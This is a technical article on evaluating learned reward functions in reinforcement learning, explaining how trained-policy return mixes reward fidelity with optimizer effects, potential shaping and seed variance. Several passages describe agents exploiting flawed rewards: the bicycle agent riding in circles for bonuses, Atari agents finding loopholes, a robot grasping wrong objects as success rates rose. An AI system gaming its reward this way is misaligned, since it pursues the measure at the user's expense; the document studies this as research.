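# Why the return of a trained policy misjudges the learned reward function behind it

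## What does the return of a trained policy measure?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. In a video game, the designer can usually use the score as the reward. Most tasks outside games have no score, and it is hard to write one that captures everything the designer cares about. Researchers therefore often fit a reward function to data about what people want, an approach called reward learning. To check whether the fitted function is right, they most often train an agent on it and see how well the agent does.

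The agent's success depends on the learned reward, the training procedure and the training environment, and a single score does not separate these influences.

### States, policies and returns

In each state of an environment, the agent chooses an action, and the environment then moves to a new state. The probabilities of these moves are the environment's dynamics. A reward function assigns a number to each step. The states, actions, dynamics and reward function, together with a distribution over starting states and a discount factor, form a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model in reinforcement learning. A policy gives the probability that the agent chooses each action in each state.

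The discount is a number γ, usually a little below 1, that shrinks later rewards. A reward that arrives t steps after the start is multiplied by γ to the power t, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 after two steps counts as 8.1. The return of one run is the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … of its rewards. The policy and the dynamics may both be random, so the return of a policy is the average over the runs it would produce. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher return, and an environment may have several optimal policies.

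Reward learning involves two reward functions. The true reward expresses what the designer or user wants, and the learned reward is what researchers inferred from data. Every policy has a return under each, and the two returns can differ widely. Here, "return" means return under the true reward unless stated otherwise, and "trained-policy return" means the true return of a policy trained on the learned reward. The regret of a policy is how much true return the user loses by running it instead of the best policy available.

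Reward functions are most often learned from preferences. A person watches two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) used clips of about 1.7 seconds and up to 6,800 labels. The usual statistical model, the Bradley-Terry model, adds up the learned reward over each clip and takes the probability that the person prefers the first clip to be exp(sum₁) / (exp(sum₁) + exp(sum₂)). Under this model, a clip whose total is one point higher should win about 73% of the time. The fitting procedure adjusts the reward function so that these predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Reward functions can also be learned from demonstrations, through inverse reinforcement learning, in which researchers look for a reward under which an expert's observed behaviour would make sense as an attempt to maximize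 it. With ratings, people score the behaviour directly, which gives more information than a comparison, but their scores tend to be poorly calibrated.

None of these sources determines the reward uniquely. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions can fit the same data equally well, even when the data are unlimited. The data can also be misleading. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives an example in which actions of type A always look worth 1 to the evaluator. Actions of type B look worth 10 in 40% of cases and 0 in the other 60%, when the evaluator overlooks their merit. B is worth 4 on average, but A wins most of the comparisons, so a reward fitted to them will rank A above B. These are good reasons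 to check a learned reward before relying on it.

### The rollout method

In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) named the usual check the rollout method. The experimenter trains a policy on the learned reward, then examines rollouts, which are recorded runs of that policy. On a benchmark, the experimenter knows the true reward and can use it to compute the policy's return. In the Atari work, for instance, the agent had no access to the game score during training, and the experimenters used that score afterwards to grade it. Outside benchmarks, the true reward is not available, so people look at what the policy does and judge whether they like it.

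Judging a learned reward by the return of a policy trained on it goes back to the earliest work on inverse reinforcement learning. The method has lasted partly because checks that skip the training have a poor record. One such check is to hold back some human comparisons and count how often the learned reward agrees with them. *R-Align* (2026) took two reward models with comparable accuracy on such tests and used each to train the same language model under the same settings. One of the resulting policies kept improving on general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks, while the other collapsed. After results like this, it is natural to trust only the trained policy, and builders of reward-model tests now often validate their tests against trained policies. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) argues for its own test on the ground that its ranking of reward models correlates better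 with the ranking of the policies trained on them, at 0.37 against 0.03 and 0.14 for two rival tests, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

The return of a trained policy is an awkward standard for evaluating a reward model. Training is expensive and noisy, and *Open Problems* points out that nobody knows how much the evaluation depends on ad hoc choices such as the algorithm, the network architecture, the amount of computation and other settings. It also warns that if human approval both supplied the training data and grades the result, whatever fooled people the first time may well fool them again.

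### Fidelity and usefulness

To explain what the rollout method gets wrong, we need a standard for learned rewards. We use fidelity, which is how far a learned reward ranks policies as the true reward does, in every environment where someone may use it. Fidelity depends on ranking because numerical agreement with the true reward is a poor guide to which policies a learned reward favors. Doubling every reward changes all the numbers but no decision. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives the converse example, in which a reward function is multiplied by a tiny positive number. The result can be arbitrarily close to its own negative, yet the two order policies in exactly opposite ways. Potential shaping, which adds to a reward the discounted change in some function of the state, preserves fidelity because it preserves the ranking.

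The definition covers all policies, not just optimal ones, because training seldom reaches an optimal policy. A reward could rank the right policy first but order all the others arbitrarily, and an optimizer that stopped partway would then produce a policy of arbitrary quality. The STARC paper criticizes EPIC, an earlier distance between rewards, partly because EPIC's guarantee covered only optimal policies.

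A reward function's usefulness for training is a different property from its fidelity. It is the extent to which a given optimizer reaches a high true return with that reward function. "Optimizer" here means the whole training procedure: algorithm, settings, budget, initial policy and random seed. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that the most faithful reward function is not always the most useful one for policy gradient, the dominant family of methods for training language models by reinforcement learning. In the simplest version of the paper's setting, the push that an output receives equals its current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. Suppose a model often produces half-right answers and only rarely fully right ones. If the reward function gives half-right answers the partial credit they deserve, they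 absorb most of the probability, and training can stall around them for an arbitrarily long time. If it wrongly gives them almost nothing, it is less faithful but more useful, because the model moves on to the fully right answers sooner.

The proof assumes simplified policies, exact gradients and a single prompt, so it does not show how common such errors are in practice. Shang and colleagues also tested accuracy measures that weight each error by its expected harm to training. These typically predicted the performance of trained language models better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak. The idea that a reward might need to fit its learner is older. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) observed in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that a reward model might have to make up for an agent's particular shortcomings, for instance by steering it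 away from unsafe states, and so might have to do something other than capture what the human wants.

The return of a trained policy measures the usefulness of one reward for one optimizer in one environment, but people routinely read it as a measure of the reward's fidelity. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) instead recommends that evaluators examine the reward mechanism itself, not only the capability of the resulting policy.

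### Splitting the regret

The gap between the two readings can be made exact. Three policies matter. Call "best" the policy with the highest true return in the environment. Call "target" the policy that is optimal for the learned reward, the one a perfect optimizer would deliver. Call "trained" the policy that the actual optimizer delivered. Writing J for true return, the regret of the trained policy is

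J(best) − J(trained) = [J(best) − J(target)] + [J(target) − J(trained)].

The bracket with "best" in it is the reward gap. It depends on the learned reward and on this environment, and no change of algorithm or budget affects it. It is never negative, since nothing beats the best policy. The other bracket is the optimizer gap, the difference that imperfect training makes. (The optimizer gap is not wholly independent of the reward, because some rewards are easier to learn from than others, but it would vanish under perfect optimization.)

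The optimizer gap can be negative because it measures true reward, while the target policy is defined as optimal under the learned reward. Suppose the learned reward contains a mistake that only a skilled policy can exploit. The target policy exploits it fully, which harms the user. A policy whose training stopped early may never have found the exploit, and so may serve the user better.

Suppose the best possible return in some environment is 100, and researchers train a policy on each of three learned rewards. All three policies get a true return of 60.

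| Learned reward | Return of target policy | Return of trained policy | Reward gap | Optimizer gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Wrong | 60 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Worse | 40 | 60 | 60 | −20 |

The rollout method scores all three rewards at 60, but they need different remedies. With the correct reward, a better optimizer would raise the return towards 100. With the wrong reward, it would change nothing, and the researchers would have to go back to the data. With the worse reward, it would lower the return from 60 to 40. Researchers who know only that the return is 60 cannot tell which remedy they need. In practice they know even less, because without the true reward they can only guess at both the 60 and the 100.

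A learned reward may have several optimal policies with different true returns. In the extreme case, the learned reward assigns the same number to everything, so every policy is optimal for it. Suppose the best policy has a true return of 100 and the trained policy has a true return of 60. If the best policy is chosen as the target, the reward gap is 0 and the optimizer gap is 40. If the target is a policy with a true return of 10, the gaps are 90 and −50. The total regret is 40 in both cases, but the split is arbitrary without a rule for choosing the target. The cautious rule is to use the worst of the optimal policies. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) considers averaging over them instead, but rejects this because, in long tasks with continuous states, training any policy takes a lot of compute and finding an optimal one is intractable. Its experiments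 instead compare how the learned and true rewards rank a large set of trajectories. The average also requires a finite list of optimal policies or some weighting over them, since an agent that chooses randomly between two optimal actions is also optimal. If the learned reward is fully faithful, the choice of target doesn't matter, because all of its optimal policies are also optimal under the true reward.

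The Atari paper of 2018 makes a similar distinction. It lists four possible causes of a poor score: the reward model failed to fit the data, the agent failed to maximize the learned reward, the annotators mislabelled clips, or the annotators wanted something other than the game score. The agent's failure contributes to the optimizer gap, and the other three causes contribute to the reward gap. To tell the causes apart, the experimenters plotted learned reward against true reward over stretches of play, where a faithful reward would give a straight line. With labels generated from the game score, the learned reward matched the true reward reasonably well in most games, so they ruled out a failure to fit the data there. With human labels on the exploration game Montezuma's Revenge, the two rewards matched badly, in part because the annotator penalized the character's death and the game does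 not.

This procedure is sensible, except that the plots covered only situations that an already trained agent got into. In Hero, the plot looked sound over long stretches, yet a new agent trained from scratch on the frozen reward found loopholes in it.

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) also gives optimization its own term, alongside terms for statistical deviation and generalization to new prompts. But it measures the optimization term on the training objective, while the optimizer gap above is measured in true reward. Worse optimization can show up as a gain only when it is measured in true reward.

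### False negatives and false positives

The rollout method yields a false negative when a faithful reward looks bad because the policy trained on it did poorly, and a false positive when an unfaithful reward looks good because the policy trained on it did well. The table shows both errors. All the rewards, including the correct one, fail at a pass mark of 80, and lowering the mark to 50 lets the two incorrect rewards pass. There is no pass mark at which only the correct reward passes.

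False negatives are easier to suspect than false positives, because a bad result prompts people to look for the cause. But Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) note in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* that when rollouts fall short of the goal, it is often unclear whether the reward or the reinforcement learning is to blame.

A false positive gives no such prompt. Gleave and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that can reach three states, A, B and C. The user likes A best, then B, then C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. An agent trained on this reward goes to A, as the user wanted. Suppose the states are worth 10, 5 and 0 to the user. The regret, the reward gap and the optimizer gap are then all zero. Neither longer training nor closer study of the agent's behaviour will reveal the mistake, because the agent never has to choose between B and C. If A becomes unreachable,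 an agent that optimizes the learned reward will go to C and earn 0, when it could have earned 5 at B.

The split of regret does not reveal this error in the original environment, because the reward gap depends on both the reward and the environment, and the mistake does not affect the gap there. The definition of fidelity therefore has to cover every environment in which someone may use the reward.

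Michaud and colleagues found a case close to this example in practice. They fitted a reward function to runs in a small grid world where an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal block and covering it. The learned function gave 1 whenever no goal block was visible and about 0 otherwise, regardless of whether the agent had reached the goal. In ordinary play this matches the true reward, since the agent hides the block by standing on it. They confirmed this behavior by feeding the function handmade scenes. The output was close to 1 when the goal was deleted from the picture, and close to 0 when there were two goals and the agent stood on one of them. Yet policies trained on the learned reward earned almost the same true return as policies trained on the true reward, both in the original grid and in a variant with two goals. They point out that the learned reward would fail badly in a grid containing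 an object that removes all the goals when touched, because the agent would have a strong incentive to touch it.

An average such as the success rate can also hide a reward model's false positives. *CriticHack* (2026) studies robots that learn from a reward model that scores images of their attempts. People often trust such a model because it separates successes from failures and because the robot's success rate rises during training. In experiments in simulation and on a physical robot, there were cases where both conditions held, yet the robot acted on the wrong object more and more often. Most of the untrained robot's failures made little progress and scored low. Picking up the wrong object looked like progress and scored higher, so training turned some of the low-scoring failures into successes and others into wrong-object failures. The success rate did not show the increase in wrong-object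 failures because it counts all failures alike.

### Does anything matter beyond the policy?

A practical reader may object that people deploy policies, so if the policy does what the user wants, it doesn't matter whether the reward function that trained it ranked B and C correctly.

Skalse and colleagues state in their paper on partial identifiability that when several rewards fit the data, it does not matter which one is learned, as long as all of them lead to the same result in the intended application. If the application is to obtain one policy for one environment, a reward that produces a good policy there is good enough. The return of the trained policy is then the right thing to measure, because the policy is what will be used.

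Many people want to use a learned reward for more than training one policy. They may later want to train a new policy on it with a stronger algorithm or a different kind of network, optimize it for longer than the original experiment did, or use it in an environment with different dynamics. According to Leike and colleagues, the advantages of learning a reward separately include being able to plug in a more capable agent as soon as one becomes available and to examine the agent's objective apart from its behaviour. These advantages are real only if the reward is faithful well beyond the policy whose return first seemed to support it. In the table above, the worse reward looks harmless when the return is 60, but the return falls to 40 with the more capable agent.

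The disagreement therefore depends on what will happen to the reward function after training, which experimenters can state in advance. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, accept that someone who needs a passable policy for the exact training environment can keep the policy and discard the reward function. They deny that such a person has learned a reward function. On their account, the person has learned a policy from preferences, using the reward function as a training aid. The return of the trained policy is adequate evidence for a researcher who claims only that, but a claim to have learned what the user wants needs a different kind of evidence.

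## How does shaping change a policy's return without changing what the reward asks for?

Designers often add hints to a reward so that an agent learns faster, a practice called reward shaping. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm tried it on an agent that had to ride a bicycle to a goal. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The agent received a bonus for heading towards the goal but no penalty for heading away, so it learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point, collecting the bonus on each lap.

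Klassen reduces the problem to a row of states in which every step earns −1 and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step forward, a step forward and then back earns 2 − 1 = 1, so an agent that repeats the pair long enough collects more than the 100 for reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 for every step back fixes this, because the pair then earns −2, as it did before the bonus. Potential shaping extends this fix to any environment.

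### Why the best policies stay the same

Take any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. When the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′, the shaped reward is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and gives up the potential of the state it leaves. Write x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃ for the states it visits in its first three steps. The shaping adds this to the return:

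[γΦ(x₁) − Φ(x₀)] + γ[γΦ(x₂) − Φ(x₁)] + γ²[γΦ(x₃) − Φ(x₂)] = γ³Φ(x₃) − Φ(x₀).

In the discounted sum of the shaping terms, the intermediate potentials cancel, because the potential added when the agent enters a state is subtracted when it leaves. After T steps, the sum is γ^T Φ(x_T) − Φ(x₀). As T grows, the discount shrinks the first term to zero, leaving −Φ(x₀). The start state does not depend on the policy, so shaping changes every policy's return from a given start by the same amount and preserves their ranking. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares this to potential energy in physics, where the energy needed to get from one point to another depends on the endpoints and not on the route. The argument does not use the dynamics, so it holds for any dynamics.

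This requires two conditions. In a task that never ends, the potential must be bounded, since otherwise the first term might not vanish. In a task with finite episodes, the discount does not remove that term, so it must be the same whatever the agent did. According to Bahrpeyma's *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the standard way to ensure this is to give every terminal state a potential of zero.

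Ng, Harada and Russell, who introduced potential shaping in 1999, also proved a converse, that any other added term changes the best policies for some reward and some dynamics. Gleave and colleagues state this more strongly, saying that in such a case no policy that is optimal with the term was optimal without it.

This is because only potential shaping adds the same total to every endless path from a given start, as Jenner and colleagues prove. Any other term favours some path over another. One can then build an environment where the agent must choose between those two paths and the true reward slightly prefers the one the term disfavours, so adding the term makes the agent choose the wrong path. Jenner and colleagues also show that the converse still holds when some moves are known to be impossible, provided that the agent can control which of the remaining states it moves to.

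Other kinds of hint may still work. Bahrpeyma stresses that the converse means only that other forms have no guarantee under all dynamics, and that a designer who can assume more about the task has more options. Skalse and colleagues characterize all the changes that preserve the best policies in a given task, a larger set that depends on the task's dynamics.

### A corridor with five states

In a simple example, an agent moves along a corridor of five states, s0 to s4. It starts at s0 and can step left or right, and a step left at s0 leaves it where it is. It earns 1 for entering s4, where the episode ends, and 0 for every other step. The discount γ is 0.9. The best policy always steps right and earns the 1 on the fourth step, so its return from s0 is 0.9³ = 0.729. From s1, s2 and s3, the best returns are 0.81, 0.9 and 1.

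Now use these best returns as the potential, with 0 for the terminal state s4.

| State | Potential | Step right, unshaped | Step right, shaped | Step left, unshaped | Step left, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | 0.729 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.073 |
| s1 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.154 |
| s2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.171 |
| s3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.19 |

For example, the shaped reward for a step left from s1 is 0 + 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81 = −0.154. A learner that looks only one step ahead can solve the corridor with this reward, because in every state the right step gives more than the left one. Without shaping, both steps give 0 everywhere except at s3, so the learner has no reward to learn from until it happens to reach the goal.

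Shaping lowers every policy's return by 0.729. The best policy's return falls from 0.729 to 0. A policy that pushes against the left wall forever had a return of 0, but now receives −0.073 on every step, for a return of −0.729. So a return of 0 is the best possible under one reward and the worst possible under the other. If a researcher trains one policy on each of two learned rewards and compares their returns, each under its own reward, the comparison doesn't show which policy is better. The researcher has to score both policies with the same reward, and to judge fidelity, that must be the true reward.

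The corridor also shows why the terminal state needs a potential of zero. Adding a constant c to every reward is equivalent to potential shaping with Φ = c/(γ − 1) in every state, so it is harmless in a task that never ends. But if every reward in the corridor increases by 0.2, the agent that walks to the goal gets 0.729 plus four discounted rewards of 0.2, about 1.42 in total. The agent that pushes against the wall gets 0.2 at every step forever, for a discounted total of 2. The best policy is now to stay away from the goal. The constant corresponds to a potential of −2 everywhere, including s4, where it should have been 0. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warn about constant shifts for this reason.

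### Shaping in learned rewards

A designer who shapes a reward knows what the potential is. A learned reward can contain shaping that nobody chose. Suppose people compare whole episodes that begin in the same state, and the Bradley-Terry model is applied to the discounted totals. Shaping subtracts the same number from both totals, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the first episode does not change. However many comparisons the researchers collect, the data fit the shaped and unshaped rewards equally well, and the fitting procedure may return either. (Short clips pin down more, because they can begin and end in different states, and the shaping then affects the two totals differently.)

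Such rewards can be hard to recognize as equivalent. Gleave and colleagues drew two reward functions, Sparse and Dense, on a three-by-three grid. Their values look quite different, but Dense is just Sparse multiplied by a positive constant, with potential shaping added, so the two have the same optimal policies under any dynamics and any distribution of start states. Gleave and colleagues' distance between rewards, EPIC, is unaffected by either change, so it is exactly 0 for this pair.

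Comparing rewards by their totals over recorded episodes can also make equivalent rewards look different. The shift of −Φ(x₀) is the same for every policy but depends on the start state. If the start is random, every policy's average return still shifts by the same amount, because the distribution of start states is the same, but the totals of individual episodes shift by different amounts. Gleave and colleagues tested this with an agent that accelerates left or right along a line. One reward gives 1 within 0.05 of the centre, and the other adds a shaping term based on distance from the centre. The distance between these equivalent rewards was 0.56 on a measure based on the correlation between episode returns, which runs from 0 for perfect agreement to 1.

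### How much shaping speeds up learning

An agent that moves at random takes n(n + 1) steps on average to cross a corridor n steps long. That is 20 steps in the corridor above, but 10,100 in one 100 steps long. The agent learns nothing from the unshaped reward until it reaches the end. Shaping the reward with the optimal values lets a learner that compares immediate rewards cross the long corridor in at most about 300 steps, because it wastes at most one step left and one step back in each state.

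There are few general results on the size of this benefit. According to Bahrpeyma's review of the theory, there are established answers to whether shaping preserves the solution, but only partial answers to whether it makes the solution easier to find. Laud and DeJong gave one partial answer in 2003. They described shaping as a way to shorten the reward horizon, which is the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. They showed that when the horizon is short, learning time grows with the size of a critical region of the environment, not with the size of the whole environment. In the five-state corridor, shaping cuts the wait for the first informative reward from four steps to one.

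*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the learner has a rough estimate of the best return from each state, correct to within a known factor. The paper's algorithm uses this estimate to scale the bonuses it gives for visiting unfamiliar states and to cap the values it assigns to those states. In a maze where the agent starts in the middle and the goal is on the right, an agent without the estimate has to explore both sides, while one with a good estimate can rule out the left half. The loss from states that are ruled out grows with the logarithm of the training time, while the loss from the remaining states grows with roughly its square root. These bounds apply to an algorithm designed to use the estimate, not to an ordinary learner that receives a shaped reward.

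The corridor example makes shaping look better than it is in one respect, because its potential came from a task that was already solved. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) points out that this is circular, since the designer needs the solution to help the agent find it. It proposes using the learner's current estimate of the values as the potential. A rough guess at the optimal values can also serve. Klassen describes a grid in which each step has a reward of −1 and a move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. An agent heading for the goal makes about 0.8 cells of progress per step, so the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8 approximates the optimal value.

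The shaping terms still cancel when the potential changes during training, as long as each step uses the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new one for the state it enters. But Bahrpeyma cautions that if the potential depends on the learner's own estimates, the guarantee that shaping preserves the best policies holds for an enlarged problem whose states include those estimates, and not necessarily for the original environment.

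### The same potential can help or hurt

Even a perfect potential does not guarantee fast learning, because much depends on the learner's initial estimates of return. In Q-learning, a widely used algorithm, the agent keeps a Q-value for each action in each state, which estimates the return from taking that action and acting well afterwards. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that a learner with a potential-shaped reward makes the same updates as one with the unshaped reward and each state's potential added to its initial Q-values. Under common rules for choosing actions, the two learners also behave identically.

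For a learner that stores a separate Q-value for each state and action, moving the shaping from the reward into the initial Q-values changes none of its decisions. Those initial values are part of the optimizer, so any effect the shaping has on the trained policy's return is an effect on the optimizer gap. Bahrpeyma advises against assuming this equivalence for neural networks.

Müller and Kudenko show how much the starting Q-values matter. They trained a Q-learning agent to cross a 25 by 25 grid, using the optimal values as the potential, so that every optimal step earned 0 and every other step earned less. When all Q-values started at 0, the agent found the way quickly but took much longer to converge. When they started at 1 or −1, it had not converged after 100,000 steps. With a starting value of 1, every action turns out worse than expected, so the agent has to try them all, possibly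 many times. With −1, even a poor action can turn out better than expected, so the agent tends to stay with whichever it tried first.

The same paper contains a cleaner test, which changes the reward but uses the same learner throughout. The experimenters added a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state and kept the potential of terminal states at zero. By the telescoping argument, this cannot change the ranking of policies, but it changes nearly every reward the learner receives. They ran the test on two standard tasks with DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, and averaged ten training runs for each constant.

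In Cart Pole, the agent moves a cart left and right to keep a pole upright and gets a reward of 1 per step, up to a total of 500. The potential was higher for small pole angles. When the shift lowered the rewards or left them unchanged, the agent learned faster than without shaping and reached a better policy. When the shift raised the rewards, its score stayed close to zero. In Mountain Car, a car must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill. The reward is −1 per step, and the potential was the car's speed. Only two of the shifts produced policies that solved the task reliably, and the better of the two added 1 to the reward for each ordinary step, cancelling the −1.

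The matching shift did not always help. In a smaller experiment on a grid with a penalty of 1 per step, it lowered the potentials by about 20, so the learner received a large positive reward whenever an episode ended, even if time had run out. Some runs found the goal very quickly. Others kept returning to the place where an earlier episode had timed out and never found the goal before training ended.

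*RECREG* (2026), a paper on keeping agents safe while they learn, reports a similar failure. On a gridworld task, an automatic form of potential shaping made learning slightly less stable and led to a suboptimal policy. With a different learning algorithm, the policy collapsed into one that was as safe as possible but earned no reward. A second scheme, also based on the idea of potential shaping, improved both safety and performance with that algorithm. The result comes from one small environment, but it fits the theory, which describes the best policies but doesn't predict which policy a learner will have when training stops.

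### What shaping does to the verdict on a reward

The Cart Pole rewards were equally faithful by construction. Someone who judged them by the rollout method would have accepted some and rejected others, and every rejection would have been a false negative. The experiments show that shaping alone can determine a reward's score when the algorithm and training budget are held fixed. They used small tasks and hand-made rewards, so we can't infer from them how often accidental shaping determines the score of a learned reward.

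Shaping can also make a wrong reward produce a higher return than a correct one. Suppose that the corridor of 100 steps ends in two doors, worth 1 and 0.95 to the user. One learned reward has both values right and no shaping. The other swaps them but includes shaping based on its own optimal values. After 1,000 steps of training with the correct reward, the agent will almost never have reached a door, so it has learned nothing and its return is about 0. After the same amount of training with the wrong reward, it walks to the door worth 0.95 and earns 95% of the best possible return. The correct reward has no reward gap and an optimizer gap of about 100%, while the wrong one has a reward gap of 5% and no optimizer gap.

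Gupta and colleagues observe that pure potential shaping is rare in applications, and that most people design heuristic rewards by hand and accept that these may be biased. In the corridor, though, a large enough training budget would reverse the order, because the agent with the correct reward would eventually find the better door and the other agent would keep choosing the worse one.

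## How can a correct reward train a poor policy?

In the corridor of 100 steps, the agent with the correct reward earned about 0 because it almost never reached a door. A faithful reward has no reward gap, so any shortfall in a policy trained on it comes from the optimizer. Sometimes the agent never finds the behaviour that earns the reward, and sometimes the outcome depends on the random seed or on small differences in code. A reward can also rank all behaviours correctly but give nearly equal scores to the ones the policy currently produces, so that training barely changes the policy.

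### Finding the reward at all

Suppose a task consists of ten yes-or-no choices, and the agent earns 1 if it gets all ten right and 0 otherwise. If that is what the user wants, the reward is correct. An agent that chooses at random gets all ten right once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 attempts on average, and it has a 38% chance of never succeeding in its first 1,000. Until it succeeds, every attempt earns 0, whether it gets nine choices right or none. With twenty choices, the reward is just as correct, but the average wait is about a million attempts, so a researcher who stops after 1,000 will almost certainly see a return of 0.

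A correct reward can also train a poor policy on standard benchmarks. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, trained agents on 56 Atari games with five implementations of PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm. All five failed on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games in which points are sparse. The agents trained on the games' own rewards, which are the true reward on this benchmark, but the rollout method would have rejected those rewards because the agents failed.

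Language models start from a pretrained policy, so they seldom have to search from nothing, but they run into the same difficulty when the starting model almost never gives a right answer. GRPO, a common algorithm for training them, samples a group of answers to each prompt and pushes the model towards those that score above the group's average. If every answer in a group gets the same score, the group provides no training signal. A model that is right 1% of the time and gives eight answers per prompt will produce at least one right answer in only about 8% of groups, so it learns nothing from the other 92%. *WinDOM* (2026), a paper on models that locate items on a computer screen, reports a failure of this sort. When it applied GRPO directly to a base model with 2 billion parameters, badly formatted answers dominated the early reward, and accuracy never passed 30%. Its best configuration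 began with distillation, in which the model learns from another model's outputs.

The space of possible behaviours doesn't have to be large for this to happen. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to decide whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation or stay silent. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and 0 otherwise. The model scored 0.536 before training and 0.520 after, on a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to speaking and staying silent. On prompts where the model was confidently wrong, all its sampled answers made the same wrong choice, so GRPO had nothing to compare. More varied sampling and longer training, which by their estimate made the usable gradient five to ten times larger, left the score at the same level. (The reward counted correct decisions, while the final score weighted the two kinds of decision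 equally, so part of the shortfall could be a reward gap.)

### Seeds, settings and code

An agent that does find the reward may still learn more in one run than in another. The random seed determines which situations the agent meets and which actions it tries, and early differences affect what it learns later. Mendi and Bent also trained the model on a second reward, which added a bonus when the decision depended on the model's written reasoning. The model scored 0.549 with this reward and 0.520 with the plain one. When they repeated training with different seeds, runs with the same reward differed by at least this much, so they declined to rank the two rewards. They warn that with one run per reward, an experimenter can mistake an effect of the seed for an effect of the reward.

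The effect of the random seed varies a great deal. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), three GRPO runs averaged 50.2, 50.2 and 49.5% over six mathematics benchmarks, although on one of the six, the 2024 AIME competition, they ranged from 24.2 to 26.5%. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports three nearly identical runs of an 8-billion-parameter agent whose average scores spread over about 1.6 to 2 points, which is small compared with the full training pipeline's 18-point gain over the base model. In robotics the spread can be much wider. *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports two seeds of a robot policy with the same exploration noise setting. One scored 0.559 without collapsing on any task, while the other scored 0.463 and collapsed on two.

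Such variation makes small differences between learned rewards hard to detect. Suppose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, and two learned rewards differ by 1 point in average trained-policy return. With n runs per reward, the standard error of the difference is √(2/n) points, so the experimenter needs eight runs per reward for the difference to be twice its standard error. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, therefore rejects any claim of a two-point gain that rests on a single seed.

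Running more seeds gives a better estimate of an optimizer's average performance, but it does not remove faults that every run shares. Hundal and colleagues gave five PPO implementations the same settings, taken from the original publication, and trained five agents per game with each. Half of the agents from three of the implementations scored above a professional human tester, compared with fewer than 15% from the other two. The experimenters suspect serious bugs in the weaker two, which both come from popular libraries. A researcher who used either of them to train on the game score would have got a poor policy on most of the 56 games, and extra seeds would only have made the poor result look more certain.

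The three good implementations also differed significantly from each other on nine games. In Atlantis, one averaged about 2.1 million points and the others about 0.9 million. The experimenters traced this to a default setting that let the higher-scoring implementation's episodes run longer. When all three had the same episode limit, the difference disappeared in Atlantis and two other games. It remained in the other six, including Chopper Command, where two implementations averaged 5,500 to 6,100 points and the third about 900. Hundal and colleagues compared the source code by hand but could not find the cause.

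Researchers have long known that results in this field depend on such details, and an older study by Islam and colleagues recommended settings for another algorithm, DDPG. Hundal and colleagues repeated three of its experiments, on a simulated running robot, with a different implementation of DDPG. The recommended batch size was still the best, but the recommended network was no longer better than a smaller one. Islam and colleagues had also found that scaling the reward affected the return, and advised leaving it unscaled, but with the new implementation this made no difference. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant does not change its fidelity, so any effect on the trained policy's return comes from the optimizer.

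### Rewards that are too flat

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identifies a failure that can occur even when the code is sound and the calculations are exact. The paper examines reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a language model learns to maximize a reward model fitted to preferences, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the initial policy.

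Their analysis turns on the difference between accuracy and reward variance. Accuracy is the proportion of pairs of outputs to the same prompt that the reward model puts in the same order as the true reward. Reward variance measures how widely the rewards of the policy's own outputs are spread. For a prompt x and a policy π, it is

Var(r) = Σ π(y|x) [r(x, y) − r̄(x)]²,

where the sum runs over all outputs y, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives output y, and r̄(x) is the policy's average reward on the prompt. This equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independently sampled outputs. Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, while variance depends on the distances between them, and mostly on the distances between outputs that the policy is likely to produce.

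If a policy gives a good answer and a bad answer equally often, a reward of 1 for the good answer and 0 for the bad one has a variance of 0.25. A reward model that scores them 0.51 and 0.49 ranks them just as accurately, but the variance of its reward is only 0.0001.

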